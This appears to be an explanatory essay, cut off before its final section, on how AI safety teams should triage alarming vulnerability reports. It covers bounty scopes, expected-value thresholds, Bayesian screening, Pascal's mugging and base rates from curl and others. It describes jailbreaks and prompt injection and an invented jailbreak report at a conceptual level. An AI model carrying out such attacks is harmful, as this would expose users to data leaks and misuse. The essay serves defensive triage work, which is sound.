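# How safety teams should triage extraordinary vulnerability claims from outside researchers

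## What these claims are and how they reach an AI developer

Vulnerability triage is the first sorting of incoming reports about flaws in a system into those to close, query, test or escalate. Software companies have long done this, and companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now do it too. Many of the reports come from people outside the company, such as academics, professional bug hunters, hobbyists and users who noticed something odd. Some would be alarming if true, like a claim that a single prompt defeats every safeguard a model has, or that a chatbot has shown the sender how to break the encryption behind online banking. Most such claims turn out to be wrong, but a few hold up, and no team has time to check them all in full.

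### The basic vocabulary

In security, a vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is a real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. These definitions come from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared form for reporting AI flaws. For example, a lock that opens with a hairpin is a vulnerability, and a burglary committed by opening it is an incident. The paper uses "flaw" more broadly, for any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or unwanted effects, whether or not anyone means harm. The broader term is necessary for AI because a model that explains how to culture a pathogen may have no bug in the ordinary sense, since every line of its code runs as the engineers intended.

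A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for only one question. The rules of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* define a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question. Others use "universal" to mean that a flaw works across models, as Longpre and colleagues do when they write of universal flaws that can affect many companies' systems at once. A reporter may well confuse the two meanings and claim that a jailbreak works across models after showing only that it works across questions, or the reverse.

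In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and the system obeys the text as if its user had written it. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to misuse the model. This difference explains much of what companies will and won't pay for.

A proof of concept is a harmless, step-by-step demonstration that the reported flaw exists. For instance, a tester might show that an assistant can leak files by making it send a dummy document from one of their own accounts to another. Severity is how much damage the flaw could do in practice. Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, a guide for people reporting flaws to the company, gives lack of critical severity as the most common reason for not accepting a report, and advises reporters to think through how an attack would unfold and how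 it would harm a user or the platform. Scope is the range of flaws that a programme covers, so a report can be true and describe a severe flaw but still be out of scope.

### Improbable, consequential, or both

"Extraordinary" can mean improbable or consequential, and people switch between the two meanings without noticing. Many reports are only one of these. If a hidden line in a web page makes a browsing assistant leak its user's private data, that is consequential, but it would surprise nobody in the field, since OpenAI (2026) lists this sort of attack among the things it pays outsiders to find. A chatbot that answered in hexameter whenever someone mentioned Tuesday would be very surprising but harmless. Both reports are easy to triage, because the team can test the leak and leave the hexameter to anyone who is curious about it.

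An extraordinary claim is one that would be both very surprising and very serious if true. Such claims are hard to triage because their improbability is a reason to close them quickly, while their potential consequences are a reason to drop everything else and investigate. Improbability and seriousness tend to grow together. For example, a reporter can change a few words to widen a claim from one model to all models, which makes it less likely to be true but more serious if it is.

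How improbable a claim seems also depends on what the reader already knows. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets past its safeguards on any question about biological threats, which suggests its staff think such a technique is possible. To a newcomer, the claim that one technique gets past the safeguards on any question may sound like a boast. A claim of permanent control over every model from every company would seem improbable even to an expert.

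### The routes a report can take

Vulnerability claims from outside researchers reach an AI developer in four main ways. Two are bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Security bounties, the oldest of the four routes, cover flaws in code and infrastructure. They can be large: Google has run its reward programmes since 2010 and, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025. Safety bounties are newer and cover harmful things the AI itself does or helps with. The third route is a general inbox, an email address or web form that usually promises no money. Finally, some people post their findings on social media, and the company learns of them at the same time as the public.

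Anthropic runs both a security bounty and a model safety programme. In rules dated May 2026, it limits the security bounty to infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are out of scope, though the company asks people to email such problems to a separate address. The model safety programme accepts universal jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it places around the model, and draw out highly specific information about biological threats. Anthropic tests these jailbreaks against a set of questions that it shares with the participants it admits. The programme excludes ordinary security flaws and jailbreaks that work well for fraud but fail on biology.

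People outside that programme can report universal jailbreaks for biological threats through a web form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. According to a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company also accepts reports of such jailbreaks that people have come across on forums and social media. The person who reports a flaw may therefore not have discovered it, and may not understand it.

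OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty. It accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing or sending messages) and makes it do harm or leak sensitive information. It also accepts reports of OpenAI's own agents carrying out forbidden actions on its website at scale, or doing something else that could plausibly cause material harm. Leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions and anti-automation controls also qualify. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, giving the example of one that produces rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

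That exclusion has exceptions. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix, and it runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risk. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such campaign, with $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that clears all five of the company's biological safety questions. The safety and security teams also reroute reports between their two programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one of the two may still reach the right team.

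Google moved AI reports out of its older programme for abuse risks and into a dedicated one in October 2025. It covers issues in which interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains. The forum post lists what Google rewards:

- harmful actions that an AI system takes against a user's account or data
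- leaks of sensitive information
- convincing phishing
- theft of a model's parameters
- manipulation of another user's AI system
- bypasses of access controls
- attacks that deny the service to other users

Accounts of Google's rules differ on prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* puts it out of scope along with jailbreaks, while the forum post gives it as an example of how a harmful action that earns a reward might happen. Both can be right if Google pays for what an injection does to a victim but not for the injection alone, which is how the list of categories reads.

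Google wants jailbreaks reported through the feedback button inside its products and won't treat them as bounty reports, according to a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's earlier post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because the programme pays whoever reports first.

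The three companies follow roughly the same rule for paying researchers. They cover attacks on another person's account or data but not getting a model to say forbidden things, though OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for biology. This is a defensible rule for payouts, but it fits badly with the most serious jailbreak claims. When a jailbreak gives real help with a weapon, the victims are not in the session but are people harmed later who have never used the product. The forum post makes a similar objection and argues that every lab should at least pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with such weapons or with cyberattacks.

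### Policies across the industry

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors from nine categories of AI product in lists by the market analyst Gartner. The researchers looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through web searches, on company websites and in the standard file that some sites publish for security contacts, and found 168 policy documents. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, they split the relevant text into 422 passages and coded each by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 and agreed closely.

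The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups. Proactive vendors, 46 of them or 17%, acknowledge AI flaws in their policies and provide a way to report them. Silent vendors, 115 or 44%, have a reporting channel but don't mention AI. The remaining 103, or 39%, are labelled "restrictive", though only seven of them refuse AI reports. The researchers could find no reporting channel of any kind for the other 96, which probably has more to do with young companies not having worked on security yet than with hostility to outsiders. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention them, but its vendor had patched one that arose from prompt injection.

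Policies that name particular flaws follow the same pattern as the big three. Unauthorised data access was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in ten of fourteen, and jailbreaks in three of eleven, though these counts are small. The most common reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws were that nobody had demonstrated an impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). The study follows policy changes only to August 2025. It classed OpenAI among the vendors that direct AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel, but the Safety Bug Bounty has since made that description out of date.

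Even when a developer has a reporting channel, reports may not arrive through it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and identified three basic faults, including that channels are hard to find, even for experienced AI researchers. This is partly because a developer often has two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives one email address for jailbreaks, and its security bounty rules of May 2026 give another.

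The forms are also incompatible. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Their categories differ too, so reporters have to rewrite a report for each recipient. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so reporters have to notify other affected organisations themselves. Anthropic asks people whose finding affects several AI services to submit a separate report to each.

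For extraordinary claims, this last fault probably does the most damage. A claim about every model concerns every company, so reviewers at each one assess it alone, unaware that a competitor may have already tested it. Longpre and colleagues propose a single form, with six required fields, for sending one report to many recipients. They refined it in sessions where security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it speeds up triage.

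### Two invented reports

Suppose two reports reach the same company on the same morning. Both are invented.

Report A is eleven pages long. Its writer claims to have discovered the "Sovereign Key", a phrase that opens the "consent lattice" beneath all language models and gives whoever types it lasting control of every model, regardless of developer. The report also uses about thirty other terms that appear in no textbook. Four pages reproduce chatbot replies stating that the key works and that the discovery is historic. The report gives no steps that another person could follow. The writer has sent it to six companies and wants a call with the chief executive by Friday.

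Report B reads, in full:

> If you paste the attached paragraph in front of a question, your model answers questions it normally refuses. I tried it on 20 such questions through the developer interface on 3 March, each in a new conversation, and got full answers to 14. The first file gives the steps and the model version. The second file is a log of all 20 tries, including the 6 that failed.

Report A looks extraordinary. Report B doesn't use the word "universal" or hint at danger, but if its 20 questions cover a range of dangerous subjects, it describes something close to what Anthropic offers $35,000 for. Its writer may not know that. If it went to a security bounty, a triager could correctly close it as out of scope, and it would be lost unless someone forwarded it. Appearance doesn't show whether either report is true, since Report A's writer might have stumbled on a real flaw and described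 it terribly, and a tidy log is not hard to make up.

Whoever triages a report can make a false dismissal, which is closing a true report, or raise a false alarm, which is spending effort on a report that turns out to be untrue or harmless. With the same staff and information, a team that closes reports more readily will have fewer false alarms and more false dismissals, but it will notice only the drop in false alarms. The team can see the hours lost to a false alarm within the week, whereas a false dismissal looks like any correctly closed ticket until somebody else finds the flaw.

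## When a claim is worth checking: probability, stakes and cost

To weigh false dismissals against false alarms, a team has to measure both in the same unit, and money is the simplest. For any report, *p* is the probability that it is true, *V* is the loss the team avoids by catching the flaw, and *c* is the cost of a check that would settle the matter. *V* includes harm to outsiders if the company cares about them.

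### The threshold

A team that checks the report pays *c* whatever the result. A team that closes it saves *c*, but with probability *p* it suffers a loss of *V* that the check would have prevented, so closing costs *p* × *V* on average. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* × *V* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *V* gives *p* > *c*/*V*. The threshold *c*/*V* is the probability above which a check is worth its cost.

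Suppose a report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the flaw would cost the company $500,000, and checking takes an hour of an engineer's time, at $150. Closing the report unchecked costs $500 on average, which is $350 more than checking it. Checking is worthwhile when the probability that the report is true exceeds 150/500,000, or 3 in 10,000, and this report's probability is more than three times that. The engineer should run the check even though they expect to find nothing. Over a thousand reports like this one, the team would spend $150,000, find one real flaw on average, and avoid a loss of $500,000.

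The result depends heavily on the inputs. An hour of work is close to the minimum for *c*. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) says that assessing one report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Stenberg leads curl, a file-transfer tool with billions of installations. If the check took three working days, *c* would be $3,600 and the threshold would be about 1 in 139. The report in the example would then no longer be worth a full check.

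*V*, the loss avoided by acting on this particular report, is harder to estimate, and people tend to set it too high. It may be much less than the damage the flaw could do. If the company's own staff would have found the flaw next week, or if nobody knows how to fix it, catching it today prevents little damage. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that AI has made outside reports less valuable in this way. When he led the security team for the programming language Go, he told new colleagues that they owed reporters a prompt response in exchange for scarce insight. Now, he writes, maintainers and attackers can run the same models as the reporter, and the bottleneck is working out which findings are real.

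Suppose the company's own scans would catch four out of five such flaws before an attacker used them. *V* drops to $100,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 667, and the example report no longer meets it. Valsorda is writing about open-source code, though, which anyone can scan. A company has less reason to assume that its staff have already tried everything a persistent stranger has tried on its chatbot.

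The natural starting point for estimating *p* is the base rate, the share of comparable past reports that proved true. A team can calculate this from its own closed tickets, though some of those may be valid reports that were wrongly dismissed.

### Ranking reports when time is short

The threshold stops being useful when more reports clear it than the team has time to check. If 1,000 reports each deserve an hour and the team has 200 hours, it needs a rule for choosing which 200 to check. Without one, it will end up checking the reports that came first or those whose reporters complain the loudest. Grant Bourzikas, the chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, describes the problem in CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. He says AI scanners tend to produce speculative findings, which is reasonable for exploring but "ruinous" for a triage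 queue, because someone has to give each finding attention before dismissing it.

The better rule is to rank reports by *pV*/*c*, the expected loss avoided per hour of checking, and to work down the list until the hours run out. Suppose a team has eight hours and nine reports, each with a *V* of $100,000. One report has a 1 in 20 chance of being true and would take all eight hours to check. The other eight each have a 1 in 100 chance and would take an hour each. The long check has the highest *p* and the highest *pV*, at $5,000. But the short checks have a *pV* of $1,000 each, or $8,000 for the same eight hours, so they rank first.

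When the queue is full, then, an hour costs more than the engineer's wage, because the team gives up its next-best use of that hour. If the last check to fit into the week is worth $1,000 an hour, the $500 report from the first example goes unchecked, even though it clears the threshold. The ranking can go wrong when a single check would fill most of the available time, since skipping it may leave hours that no other check fits into. This matters little when most checks are short.

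### A quick screen and what it does to the odds

Teams can also save time by looking at everything briefly before checking anything in full. Take a queue of 1,000 reports with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A five-minute screen passes 95% of the true reports and 10% of the untrue ones, and each report that passes gets a one-hour check. On average, the work divides like this:

| | True reports | Untrue reports | Hours of work |
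|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, five minutes each | 1 | 999 | 83 |
| Pass the screen, one hour each | 0.95 | 99.9 | 101 |
| Fail the screen, no further work | 0.05 | 899.1 | 0 |

The total is about 184 hours, compared with 1,000 for checking every report in full. The team misses 5% of the true reports, or one in every 20,000 reports it receives. With *V* at $500,000, those misses cost $25,000 per thousand reports, while the screen saves about $122,000 of staff time.

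Bayes' rule shows how the result of the screen should change *p*. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a piece of evidence appears with true reports than with false ones. True reports pass the screen 95% of the time and false ones 10%, so the ratio for a pass is 9.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 9.5 gives roughly 1 to 105, a probability of about 1 in 106. The report is still almost certainly false, but an hour spent on it now avoids a loss of about $4,700 on average, up from $500.

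For a report that fails the screen, the ratio is 5% to 90%, or 1 in 18, and the odds fall to about 1 in 18,000. An hour on such a report is worth $150 only if *V* is above roughly $2.7 million. When a type of flaw has a *V* above that figure, the team would want the full check whatever the screen's result, so it might as well skip the screen. Universal jailbreaks for biological weapons are plausibly one such type.

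The 95% figure may be too high. Vivian Voss recounts an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe published in *Nature* in 2005, in which trained observers searched images for targets. They missed about 7% of the targets when these were common, but 30% or more when they were rare, even when the researchers had warned them of the effect. Someone screening a queue with one true report in 1,000 is looking for a very rare target. If the screen missed 30% of true reports, the misses would cost $150,000 per thousand reports, more than the screen saves in staff time. Reading reports is a different task from searching images, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower, and a team can find out only by measuring its own screen.

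### Evidence for believing and evidence for testing

People often cite the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" to justify closing a surprising report. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the slogan's popularity to a 1979 book by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was writing about levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming complains that others have since used the word against anything that departs from majority opinion.

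The Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed this idea long before Sagan, in his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*. Hume argues that we trust witnesses because, in our experience, testimony usually matches the facts. When a witness reports something that our experience makes very unlikely, we have to weigh that experience against our experience that witnesses are usually right. Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more likely that the event happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken, and he rejects the less likely explanation.

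In terms of odds, Hume believes a claim once its odds are better than even. If the claim starts at 1 to 999, he needs testimony with a likelihood ratio above 999 to believe it, and a ratio of about 19,000 to be 95% sure. "Extraordinary evidence" then means evidence with a likelihood ratio large enough to outweigh the odds against the claim. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defends a Bayesian reading of the slogan, in which a probability is always relative to some stock of knowledge. For example, Hume thinks an Indian prince who had never seen frost reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first accounts of it, although they were true.

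Deming distrusts definitions that rest on probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace called an event extraordinary if it belongs to a very small class, like drawing the one black ball from an urn of a million. Deming replies that scientists never know what is in the urn. Marcello Truzzi, who put forward a stricter version of the slogan, called something extraordinary when it is unexpected, but people expect different things. Following Hume, Deming calls a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict it exactly, and he defines extraordinary evidence as a huge number of observations that support the claim. People have seen countless stones fall, so a hovering stone would be an extraordinary claim. Those observations never contradicted the claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly, because the stones had no wings or engines.

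This warning is useful for triage, since a thousand failed jailbreaks on last year's model are weak evidence against a new technique on this year's. But Deming takes it too far by holding that earlier failed trials no longer count against a claim if even one condition differs. Every report differs from earlier ones in some way, so that standard would rule out using any base rate.

Strong evidence does not have to be plentiful. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that anyone can toss a coin 20 times and write down the sequence. The odds against that exact sequence were about a million to one, yet a single look is enough to believe it came up, because you would be so unlikely to see it otherwise. A clean reproduction of an attack on the company's own system can similarly settle a claim that a hundred more testimonials would not.

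All of these definitions are about when to believe a claim. Deciding whether to test it is a separate decision with a much lower threshold. In the running example, a team needs a likelihood ratio of 19,000 to be 95% sure that the report is true. An hour's check is justified if *p* is above 1 in 3,333, and the report starts at 1 in 1,000 before its writer has offered any evidence. A team can therefore disbelieve a report and still have good reason to check it. Sagan wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", while putting the burden of proof on the people making the claim.

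Warning other companies or taking a product offline is expensive and embarrassing if the report is wrong, so a team should be much surer of the report before doing either than before spending an hour checking it in a test environment.

### When the reporter names the stakes

A low bar for testing is open to abuse. If the team takes *V* from the report, a reporter can get anything checked by describing a big enough disaster. Suppose a reporter claims that $1 trillion is at risk. Even at a probability of one in a billion, *pV* is $1,000, which is more than the $150 cost of a check. Report A, with its claimed key to every model in the world, would go to the top of the queue.

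Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the original version, from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. A short phrase can name such a number, so making it bigger adds little to the complexity of the story, and the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Anyone who decides by multiplying the two should therefore hand over the money. Yudkowsky was sure that this was wrong but had no satisfactory explanation.

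*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back many times its value the next day. Pascal doubts him. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, and Pascal, who sees no flaw in the mathematics, hands over the wallet.

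*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares Pascal's mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins. Nobody should agree to go first in that game, and on this view Pascal's mistake was to state a probability before he had heard the mugger's promise. In triage, likewise, *p* has to be the probability of the claim as written, and it should be lower the broader the claim is.

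Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, doubt that it is enough to make the probability fall as fast as the reward rises. In their example, Pascal proposes a formula that does this. The mugger then brings in a boss and a crowd of associates who multiply the reward, and Pascal needs a new formula. His only reason for adopting it is that he wants to keep his wallet.

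Hiller and Hasan themselves answer that there may be many muggers. For every absurdly unlikely reward for paying, there is an equally unlikely reward for refusing, which Pascal overlooks only because nobody is there to describe it. Triage is similar, because the hours spent on Report A have to come from other reports, and one of those, perhaps Report B, may describe a disaster that its writer never noticed.

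They also apply Bayes' rule to the mugger's pitch. A being with limitless powers would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one is evidence against having those powers. The same rule applies to predictions of catastrophe in a report. Anyone can write them, so their likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, and it is below 1 if false reports contain them more often than true ones.

Another option is to treat enormous claims as enormously improbable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky examines the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to reduce a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people it would let you affect. Someone who followed this rule strictly would have to keep refusing even after the mugger tore open the sky, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome the penalty. Similarly, a safety team that had ruled out in advance an exploit that works on every model couldn't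 recognise a real one. Yudkowsky still ends up favouring a penalty of this kind because he has nothing better. He also points out that the original paradox needs numbers far larger than anything in the visible universe, and that high stakes alone don't make a claim unlikely. The losses in a vulnerability report are finite, so safety teams face the milder problem of exaggerated claims.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't help much either. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan suggests that AI agents should disregard any outcome less likely than a breakdown of their own reasoning. That cut-off would be far below 1 in 1,000, so most reports would stay in the queue. A team that set the cut-off at 1 in 100 would close all 1,000 reports in the example queue one at a time, including the true one.

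The most practical remedy is to set *V* by type of flaw before any reports arrive. The team lists the types it can foresee, such as leaks of a user's private data or universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, and estimates a loss for each, so that a reporter's wording doesn't affect *V*.

Two replies to Pascal's mugging support setting a figure for the stakes in advance. Karnofsky (2011), in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, argues that the rougher an estimate is, the further one should adjust it towards what is normal for such cases. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own estimates when he plans for future muggings. A triager who opens an alarming report on a Friday evening is also likely to misjudge the stakes, and is better off using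 a figure that someone chose earlier, under less pressure.

A reporter can still claim the type with the highest *V* on the list, so the team should assign the type itself, based on what an attacker could do if the steps in the report worked. Report A has no steps, so the team would have to invent a test for it, which raises *c* and lowers its ranking however grand its claim. The list will also have gaps, so someone has to set *V* by hand when a report describes an unforeseen kind of flaw.

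Some claims keep a very high *V* under this system. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger no longer claims magical powers and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. Reports about biological weapons are more like Balfour's version than Bostrom's, because the stakes are real whether or not the reporter mentions them.

### The unequal cost of the two errors

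Casey Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, thinks that false dismissals do far more harm than false alarms. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) reckons that a false alarm wastes an hour. After a false dismissal, the team misses the bug and also loses the researcher, who learns that the queue isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw might not report it. If he is right, *V* should include the reports that a team will never receive because it dismissed someone. This raises *V*, whereas Valsorda's argument lowers it. Both effects can be real, since a company may find a flaw with its own tools and still lose the researcher it ignored.

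Bugcrowd designed its queues to avoid dismissing a real vulnerability, almost no matter how much work that took. Ellis still believes in the principle but says the design is breaking. Obvious junk can be closed quickly. Plausible reports that turn out to be false take longer, because each gets the benefit of the doubt and a skilled person needs an hour to disprove it. That was manageable while such reports were rare. Now that AI has made them almost effortless to write, Ellis guesses that true and false reports have both increased about tenfold.

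According to figures from a talk by Joe Miller, Microsoft's queue now receives around 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but checking those reports still takes at least 2,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 15 people. With a tenth of the submissions, checking them at an hour each would have taken only 420 hours a month, even at the peak rate.

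A team that must never miss anything in effect treats *V* as unlimited. The threshold *c*/*V* is then practically zero, so every plausible report qualifies for a full check. Once the team runs out of hours, true reports wait behind false ones, and an attacker can exploit a flaw whose report is still waiting as easily as one the team has dismissed. The hour that Ellis assigns to a false alarm is then also too low, because it leaves out the check the team could have done instead.

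Too many false alarms can lead people to dismiss real ones. Voss reports that between 85% and 99% of alarms from hospital monitors are false or need no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. Coverity is a commercial tool that scans code for bugs. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a thread on the Linux news site LWN, the commenter pm215 says its makers learned from experience that a false-positive rate above 30% was definitely bad. They aimed for less than 20% and, when they had to choose, preferred fewer false positives to finding more bugs. This makes sense for a scanner, because it can't help customers who have stopped reading its output. A safety team can't adopt the same target for extraordinary claims, because keeping false alarms below 30% would mean checking only reports that were, on average, at least 70% likely to be true.

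## How often reports turn out to be true

To estimate *p* from its past tickets, a team has to decide which of them count as true, and organisations that publish figures use different criteria. The curl project has the longest public record. Its maintainers have counted reports since they launched a bug bounty in April 2019.

### The record at curl

*curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) counts 477 reports up to October 2024. Curl's security team confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and gave each an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Another 92 (19%) described real bugs with no effect on security, 311 (65%) described no bug, and one was still open.

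Six months later, *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, which Stenberg posted under the name bagder, lists 78 confirmed reports out of 520, still 15%. But subtracting the earlier totals leaves 43 new reports and only five new confirmations, or 12%. An all-time average moves slowly because old reports outnumber new ones, so it is a poor guide when conditions are changing.

The posts leading up to Stenberg's *The pressure*, from May 2026, show that the share of curl's vulnerability reports that turned out to be true changed quickly, falling sharply and then recovering. Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. From the start of 2025, the share was below 5%, as AI-written reports poured in. The team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and in March it resumed taking them through HackerOne, the bounty platform it had briefly left.

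By April, the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 pace, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). With twice as many reports and three times the 2025 confirmation rate, there were about six times as many true reports. A new report arrived every 20 hours on average that month, and about ten arrived each day for a stretch in October, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of 24 October 2026.

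Stenberg's letters for September 2026 count confirmed flaws but not incoming reports, so they show a heavy workload without giving a confirmation rate. In the *Daniel's week* letter of 13 September, he had cleared the queue with 13 flaws confirmed, and by the letter of 25 September, 22 were waiting for publication. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls a confirmed share of 11% lower than the year's average, which suggests that most of the recovery had lasted into November. By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, close to the 87 it confirmed in nearly seven years of paying for them.

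### Directus and Microsoft

Directus, which makes open-source software for managing databases and web content, received between 31 and 39 reports a year from 2023 to 2025 and published a security advisory for 44 of the 107, or about 41%. In the first half of 2026 it received 230 reports and published 11 advisories, a rate of about 5%, according to van Zanten (2026), in *AI is straining vulnerability disclosure for maintainers*.

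That 5% probably underestimates the share of reports that were true. Van Zanten, the company's technology chief, also writes that Directus accepted substantially more outside findings in 2026 than in earlier years, which is hard to reconcile with 11 advisories unless some accepted findings had not yet led to one. Directus closed no reports as duplicates between January 2022 and February 2026, but it has closed about 40% of reports as duplicates since then. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, though catching it a second time prevents no further loss. Without the duplicates, the published share would be roughly 8%.

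Microsoft's figure of 24%, from Miller's talk, is the share of reports with nothing to fix. The remaining 76% isn't comparable to curl's 15%, because a report can give engineers something to fix without describing a vulnerability. The 24% should be compared instead with the share of curl reports that were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, which was 65% up to October 2024 and about 40% in 2026, going by Stenberg's figures.

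| Queue | Period | Reports | What counts as true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | Confirmed vulnerability | 15% |
| curl | 2025 | Over twice the pace of earlier years | Confirmed vulnerability | Below 5% |
| curl | March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 pace | Confirmed vulnerability | 15–16% |
| Directus | 2023 to 2025 | 107 | Published advisory | 41% |
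| Directus | January to June 2026 | 230 | Published advisory | 5% |
| Microsoft | At the peak of empty reports | Not given | Anything to fix | 58% |
| Microsoft | Autumn 2026 | About 10,000 a month | Anything to fix | 76% |

Few other organisations publish such numbers. Ellis explains that bounty platforms sort reports for customers they can't name and have a commercial interest in how the statistics look, and that most vendors either lack the data or don't want to admit that nearly half the reports they received were invalid. The public rates therefore come mainly from open-source projects and one very large company, and a mid-sized AI developer may not resemble either.

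### Invented, harmless or exaggerated

A report can be wrong because the flaw doesn't exist, gives an attacker nothing, or is much less serious than the reporter believes. Most statistics count the last kind of report as true.

People who complain about AI slop usually mean machine-written reports that look competent but describe flaws that don't exist. Such reports were a large part of curl's trouble in 2025. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that they have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026.

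Harmless bugs make up a growing share of curl's reports, rising from 19% in the years up to 2024 to about 43% in 2026. The share was higher still in a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received on 5 November 2026 from Anthropic, which uses its own AI to scan open-source projects for flaws. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as plain bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the weakness it described. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. A safety team sees the same pattern when a jailbreak gets past a refusal but the answer contains nothing that would help anyone do harm.

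Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability is a matter of judgement, and the standard can change. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then withdrew the confirmation (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026). In the autumn the project tightened the criteria for its lowest severity grade, so some reports that would have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring now count only as bugs. This change may explain part of the gap between the 11% for Anthropic's batch and the 15% in the spring.

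Stenberg wrote in 2024 that reporters normally rate a problem several degrees worse than the security team does. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he writes that underrating a problem is "basically unheard of" and that the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below the two highest severity grades. Of the 73 vulnerabilities confirmed by October 2024, three were graded high and none critical.

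An extraordinary claim has to be serious as well as true, so the relevant count is those three reports, or 0.6% of the 477. A team that multiplied the 15% rate by the *V* of a disastrous flaw would overestimate the value of a check by a factor of 24.

### Why the rate fell and then recovered

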